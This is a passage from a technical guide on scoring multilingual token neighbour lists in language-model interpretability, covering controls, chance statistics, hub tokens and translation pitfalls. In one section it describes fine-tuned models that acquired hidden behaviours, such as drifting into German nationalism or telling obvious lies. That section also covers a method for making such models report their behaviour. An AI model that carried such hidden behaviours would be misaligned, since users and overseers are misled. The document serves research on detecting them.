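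The layer map also includes whole sentences, which are a harder test than single nouns, but patching in the right sentence helped only a little. The gain on the reading questions was large. However, the patch may have carried little more than the letter of the correct answer, so the gain doesn't show that the model transferred the meaning of a passage.

Concepts that languages divide differently are a more serious problem. The word list that Schut and colleagues used gives three Chinese translations for "brother": 哥哥 (older brother), 弟弟 (younger brother) and 兄弟 (brothers). For "serendipity", it gives the German phrase *glücklicher Zufall* ("lucky coincidence"), which is broader than the English word. Schut and colleagues did not report steering results for these words separately.

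"Brother" would be a good test of whether languages share a word's whole meaning, because Chinese distinguishes 哥哥 (older brother) from 弟弟 (younger brother). If a patch from an English prompt led to 哥哥 and 弟弟 about equally often, the model would seem to share a general concept and choose the age only when it writes Chinese. A patch from 弟弟 into a Chinese definition prompt should preserve "younger", but averaging it with English "brother" might weaken that information. The average could then still translate correctly into English while losing the age. For such words, the rise in probability that counts as success for "book" would not show that the whole meaning is shared.

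## How to check a neighbour list with translation

Translating a neighbour list takes far less work than an intervention, so it usually comes first. But readers can easily see what they hope to find in the translations. Many tokens have several meanings in several languages, a fragment can begin dozens of words, and a list of 100 tokens nearly always contains a few that fit. It therefore helps to decide what counts as a match before anyone sees the translations.

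### The procedure

1. Write down the concept, the layer, the score (cosine or dot product) and the cut-off *k*, which is the number of tokens to read. Include examples of words that would not count. If a fitted lens produced the list, note the language of its fitting text too, since that can change the language of the tokens.
2. Decode every token into readable text.
3. Record each token's script with a program, then list every language in which the token is a word.
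4. Mix the tokens with tokens from control lists, shuffle them, and give them one at a time to a translator who doesn't know the concept. The translator should give all common meanings and may answer "fragment" or "unknown".
5. Ask a second person or model to label each gloss against the concept, without revealing which list the token came from.
6. Merge variants of one word, such as *German*, *german* and *Germans*, and count what remains under each label.
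7. Do the same for the control lists and compare the counts.

For the concept "Germany", the labels might look like this:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Translation | 德国 (Chinese) |
| Transliteration | जर्मनी (Hindi, pronounced *jarmanī*) |
| Related word | *Berlin* |
| Fragment | *Deut*, which may begin *Deutschland* |
| Unrelated | *Daten* (German for "data") |

जर्मनी is also the ordinary Hindi word for Germany, so it could go in either of the first two rows. Counting it as a transliteration is stricter, because a match in sound alone might explain its place in the list.

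The cut-off matters because variants can fill the top of the list. When He and colleagues searched for the tokens nearest to "bug" minus "insect", words related to the software sense, including *debug*, *glitch* and *flaw*, came just below the top 12, at about half the cosine of the leading variants of "bug". For "bug" minus "error", even the top 30 contained only variants and translations of those two words.

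### Decoding the tokens

Many recent models, including Qwen3, build their vocabularies from bytes. In the raw vocabulary, unaccented Latin letters look normal, so *Deutschland* is readable, but accented letters and other scripts look garbled. The entry for 德国 ("Germany") looks like å¾·åĽ½. The tokenizer's decoding function restores any character whose bytes are all in the token.

Some tokens have no translation because they hold only part of a character. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes in UTF-8, the standard encoding, and a token may hold only the first two. The two bytes that begin 花 ("flower") also begin 63 other characters. Unicode orders Chinese characters by their main component, so several of these are also plant words, including 芋 ("taro"), 芹 ("celery") and 芽 ("bud"). A token made of those two bytes could well belong near a direction for plants, even though it can't be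 translated. It should count as a fragment, with a note of the characters it could begin.

A list can also contain rows that correspond to no token. He et al. point out that the unembedding matrix of Qwen3.5-9B and its tokenizer differ in size. Any row without a token should be dropped before ranking.

### The German-cities list

Kutsyk and Zieliński used translated scoring to find out why their method worked poorly on one model. The method trains a fine-tuned model to describe its own hidden behaviour, using a direction that represents that behaviour. They had fine-tuned this model, Qwen3-14B, to answer requests such as "Name a place related to the number 91" with former German cities like Danzig. The training data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to bring up German nationalism and Nazi-era history in other conversations.

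Their usual direction is the model's average hidden state on its fine-tuning prompts, *P*, minus its average on neutral prompts, *N*. They suspected that fine-tuning had changed the model's response to neutral prompts too. Adding and subtracting the original model's neutral average shows why that would be a problem:

$$\bar h^{\text{tuned}}(P)-\bar h^{\text{tuned}}(N) = \big[\bar h^{\text{tuned}}(P)-\bar h^{\text{orig}}(N)\big] - \underbrace{\big[\bar h^{\text{tuned}}(N)-\bar h^{\text{orig}}(N)\big]}_{\text{neutral trace}}$$

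If the neutral trace already contains something German, the usual direction loses it.

One study applied the logit lens to the neutral trace and read the top 100 tokens at several layers. A token counted as a hit if it contained any string from a word list for the behaviour, regardless of capitalisation. The word list included Chinese, Japanese and German terms because those languages dominated the top-100 lists. At layer 32 of 40, the German-cities trace had 12 hits.

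Two other models had no hits. One gave poisonous fish recipes and the other told obvious lies, and each had its own word list. This might only mean that the word lists were poor. Kutsyk and Zieliński ruled this out for the fish model with a positive control. They decoded the change that fine-tuning had made on recipe prompts and got 10 hits with the same word list at the same layer.

They also added each neutral trace back to its model while asking the model about unusual behaviour. The German-cities model named its behaviour on three more of the 12 prompts, the fish model on seven fewer, and the lying model on one fewer. These results agree with the token lists, though 12 prompts is a small test.

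### English-only and translated scoring

The published top tokens for the German-cities trace are *Germany*, *Germans*, *German*, *Deutschland*, *Hallo*, *GmbH*, *Entwicklung* and *Daten*. The number that count depends on the rule:

| Rule | Tokens added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| English words for Germany and its people | *Germany*, *Germans*, *German* | 3 |
| Their translations | *Deutschland* | 4 |
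| Any German word | *Hallo* ("hello"), *GmbH* (a type of company), *Entwicklung* ("development"), *Daten* ("data") | 8 |

Translation adds only one token here. The larger increase comes from counting German words regardless of meaning. The study's word list included *hallo*, *gmbh* and *entwicklung*, which is reasonable because its purpose was to detect a general German influence. Counting these words as translations of a concept would be a mistake, because a direction that only favoured German text would promote them too.

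The missing tokens could help separate the two explanations. The published list leaves out non-Latin equivalents and contains at most eight of the 12 hits. The others probably include 德国 and ドイツ, the Chinese and Japanese words for Germany, since both were in the word list. A preference for German text would not explain either word, so they would be better evidence for the concept than *Hallo* or *Deutschland*.

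The word list also shows why the order of the steps matters. Few people would think of "development" in advance as a sign of German cities, so *entwicklung* was probably added after someone saw it in the output. Adding a language because it is common in the neighbour list is fairly harmless, but adding a word because it appears there guarantees a match. One remedy is to build the word list from the tokens at one layer, or from those with odd ranks, and then score the rest.

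### How many hits to expect by chance

Suppose the match rule admits *M* of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary. A random list of *k* tokens then contains, on average,

$$E = \frac{kM}{V}$$

hits. Qwen3 has roughly 150,000 tokens. If a rule for Germany admits 60 of them, a random top-100 list contains 100 × 60 / 150,000 = 0.04 hits. If the tokens were independent draws, the probability of 12 or more hits would be below $10^{-25}$.

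The figure of 60 is an illustration. The real count comes from running the match rule over the whole vocabulary, and it can be much larger than the number of words in the word list, mainly because the rule matches substrings. The word list for the lying model includes *lie* and *lying*, which also match *client*, *believe* and *applying*. In the German list, *hallo* matches *shallow* and *Halloween*, and *reich* matches *Bereich* ("area"). The exact count hardly matters for the German-cities result, though, because the rule would have to match 18,000 tokens before a random list averaged 12 hits.

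Each added language raises the expected number. If language *L* adds $M_L$ tokens that no earlier language has contributed, then

$$E = \frac{k}{V}\sum_L M_L$$

If 20 tokens in each of 30 languages count as matches, there are 600 possible matches, and a random top-100 list contains 0.4 of them on average. The probability of at least one match rises from about 4% to 33%, so a single foreign match is weak evidence when the translator could search every language.

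### Why random tokens are too weak a control

The calculation assumes that the tokens in a list are unrelated, but neighbours come in clusters. The forms of "bug", for example, are close together, so a direction that happens to lie near one will usually lie near the others.

Suppose the 60 admitted tokens form six groups of ten, and the members of a group always appear together. The average is still 0.04 hits, but the probability of ten or more hits is about 0.4%, compared with $3\times10^{-21}$ for independent tokens. Merging variants before counting removes much of this effect, but not all of it, since related words such as *Berlin* and *Deutschland* also cluster.

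Control directions handle the problem better because their lists contain the same clusters. A random direction is the easiest control to produce. Kutsyk and Zieliński made a more careful control for a different test by applying the same random rotation to their behaviour vectors at every layer, which preserved the length of each vector and the angles between vectors at different layers. Training with the rotated vectors produced no correct self-reports in 500 attempts. The same rotation could be used to produce control lists.

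A random direction is a weak control because differences between real hidden states reflect topics, languages and formats, so their token lists often have some theme. The fairest controls are directions computed by the same procedure for other concepts. He and colleagues used unrelated word pairs as controls when they retrained their dictionary of features. The new dictionary recovered about 75% of the expected tokens for the same pair and 1.4% for unrelated pairs.

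For German cities, a good control would be a model fine-tuned to name French or Polish cities. Another would be a direction for German text in general. If the neighbour list for that direction also contained *Deutschland* and *GmbH*, the original list would be little evidence that its direction represents Germany as a subject.

All the control lists need scoring with the same word list. If *b* of *n* control directions have at least as many hits as the direction of interest, a simple estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

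$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

The German-cities comparison had only two other models, so *p* could not fall below 1/3 even if both scored zero on the German word list. A gap of 12 hits is more informative than the rank alone, however. With 99 controls, the smallest possible *p* is 0.01.

### Hub tokens

Some tokens appear in list after list, whatever the concept. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, studied these hubs in five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted how many points have a given token among their *k* nearest neighbours:

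$$N_k(t) = \#\{x : t \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } x\}$$

When tokens are compared with each other and each neighbour list holds the 10 nearest (*k* = 10), a token appears in about 10 lists on average. A token was classed as a hub if it appeared in at least 100 lists.

Hubs arise partly because distances between points in many dimensions are similar. In one of the study's examples, which used random points in 300 dimensions, most pairs were about 25 units apart and none were closer than 20. A point slightly nearer the centre than the rest can then become the nearest neighbour of many others without resembling them.

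When Nielsen and colleagues compared rows of the unembedding matrix by distance, the leading hubs were mostly junk. In Pythia they were line breaks and long runs of spaces, and in OLMo they were fragments such as *glimp* and *taxp*. The junk in Mistral-7B is more misleading because it includes Cyrillic text from октября, февраля and сентября, the Russian for "October", "February" and "September". Anyone who translated these in a neighbour list might conclude that the direction represented months or dates.

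Ranking by cosine doesn't reliably remove hubs. All the models except OLMo still had strong hubs when the researchers gave every row the same length, which produces the same order as cosine. The study looked for the neighbours of token rows, so hubs for concept directions may differ.

A standard remedy is cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, which Lample and colleagues introduced in 2018 for matching words between languages. Adapted to a direction *v* and a token *t*, it is

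$$\text{CSLS}(v,t) = 2\cos(v,u_t) - r(v) - r(u_t)$$

Here $r(v)$ is the average cosine between *v* and its *K* nearest tokens, and $r(u_t)$ is the average cosine between the token's row and the *K* nearest directions in a large collection. A typical choice is *K* = 10. Within one list $r(v)$ is the same for every token, so only $r(u_t)$ can change the order. These invented numbers show the effect:

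| Token | Cosine with *v* | $r(u_t)$ | CSLS + $r(v)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| октября (hub) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 德国 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The hub ranks first by cosine, but it is nearly as close to many other directions, so 德国 overtakes it after the correction.

The collection of directions needs to cover many subjects. If they all concerned European countries, 德国 would have a high $r(u_t)$ and drop down the list. A collection like the 1,036 directions that Scherbakov and colleagues built from pairs of opposites would work, if it came from the same model and layer.

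CSLS is less suitable for a logit-lens reading of what a model is about to write, because the hubs there are common tokens such as *the*, *and* and the comma, which are often the right prediction. On one set of texts, Pythia was correct 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% of the time otherwise. Discounting hubs would hide real information about the model's prediction, although common words still shouldn't count as evidence for a concept.

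### Where translation goes wrong

Chinese and Japanese share many characters, which can make it impossible to tell which of the two languages a single token belongs to. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, had this problem when applying the logit lens to a model trained to reason in Japanese, so the study reported only whether tokens were English or non-English. For whole passages, Jinnai could treat any hiragana character as a sign of Japanese, but this test doesn't work for a token like 東京 ("Tokyo"), which contains no hiragana.

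The ambiguity between Japanese and Chinese often doesn't affect the concept. For example, 減少 means "reduction" in both languages. It matters for 娘, which is "daughter" in Japanese but usually "mother" in Chinese, and for 手紙, which is a letter in Japanese and toilet paper in Chinese. The translator should give the Japanese and Chinese meanings of such tokens, but the final count should include each token only once.

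False friends cause the same trouble in the Latin alphabet. *Gift* is German for "poison", so a translator who knows the concept will naturally read it as German near a direction for poisonous recipes and as English near a direction for birthdays. A blind translator would give both meanings, and the token could then count as uncertain.

Fragments leave even more room for interpretation. *Deut* could begin *Deutschland*, *Deuteronomy* or *deuterium*. Before counting a fragment as a match, a careful reader would look up all the common words that contain it and check that most of them fit the concept. Some fragments pass this check easily. For example, *enggunakan*, which Wen-Yi and Mimno left without a gloss in one of the mT5 lists, almost certainly comes from Malay *menggunakan* ("to use").

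Dictionaries contain fewer than half of the entries in large multilingual vocabularies, so a token without a dictionary entry is unknown rather than unrelated to the concept. If 12 tokens in a list of 100 fit the concept and 30 are unknown, the number that fit is between 12 and 42.

A language model can translate many more words than a dictionary lists, but it can also interpret almost any token to fit the rest of a list. The gloss "lowering, reduction" for пони in the safety list from Gemma 3 12B may be an example. A translator who sees the token beside 降低 and "lowering" has good reason to choose that gloss, while one who sees only пони would probably answer "pony". Both answers are defensible, but only the second is independent of the other tokens. A useful test is to give the same translator several control lists and ask for a theme. If it finds themes in those just as readily, the theme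 it finds in the real list is weak evidence that the tokens are related.

### Automated descriptions of token lists

For the feature dictionaries of He and colleagues, a language model drafted a short description of each feature's top tokens, and one of the researchers checked 99 of these descriptions. In 85 cases the tokens had a readable meaning, while in the other 14 they shared only a form, such as being single capital letters. Only 66 descriptions were both relevant to the example and attached to a feature that pushed the score in the right direction.

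The gap between 85 and 66 matters for neighbour lists because a list can be coherent and still be unrelated to the concept. In a sentence about a jury, for instance, a feature with the top tokens *happy* and *happily* slightly raised the score for "guilty". The researchers learned nothing about the legal meaning from the feature's description, although it was accurate.

The team also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the top 20 tokens for each feature, without the labels or examples, and asked it to classify the tokens as coherent, mixed or alike only in form. Three separate runs agreed on 93% of the 91 distinct features, and their majority vote matched the researcher on 82% of the 99 labels. Where they differed, the model usually chose "coherent". This bias would be expected from a reader that looks for themes, but the differences could also arise because the researcher had seen more context or was wrong.

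Some of those lists, such as the one for mosquitoes, were multilingual. The audit did not score them separately, so it can't show whether the model judges multilingual lists as accurately as English ones.

*LatentLens* (2026) tested a GPT-5 judge on descriptions of image patches inside language models. The judge saw the image and the top five descriptions from one of three reading methods, two of which return vocabulary tokens. It agreed substantially with human judges on 1,020 cases (Cohen's kappa 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A patch passed if any of its five descriptions fitted. This rule is lenient for token lists. If each unrelated token had a 5% chance of seeming to fit, 23% of lists of five unrelated tokens would pass.

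Better multilingual evidence exists for descriptions written from passages of text instead of tokens. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels for sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 3 27B. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert one to the other without changing a word. The study took 300 sentences and selected features that had labels about content and responded to both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase. It then measured how often those features failed to respond to other versions:

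| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

English and Russian had an advantage because the selection used those two languages. This doesn't affect the comparison between the Serbian scripts, where the gap grew from almost nothing at layer 16 to about a third at layer 53. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Karne notes that a more general feature may have responded in its place.

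An accurate English description of a feature can still give the wrong idea of where the feature is active. Likewise, a Cyrillic word in a neighbour list doesn't show that the direction responds to Cyrillic text.

A description should also be tested on examples that weren't used to write it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) tested descriptions of 540 features this way, using text in 15 languages. GPT-4.1 wrote each description from 40 passages that activated the feature. For each scoring method, a model then used the description to judge 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. Writing the descriptions cost about $5, and testing them cost about $45.

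The same idea works for a neighbour list. One model can describe the tokens with odd ranks, and another can use that description to pick out the even-ranked tokens from an equal number of control tokens. Guessing would score 50%. It helps to score English and non-English tokens separately, because if the second model picks out *reductions* and *lowering* but does no better than guessing on the non-English tokens, the translations have not yet added any evidence.
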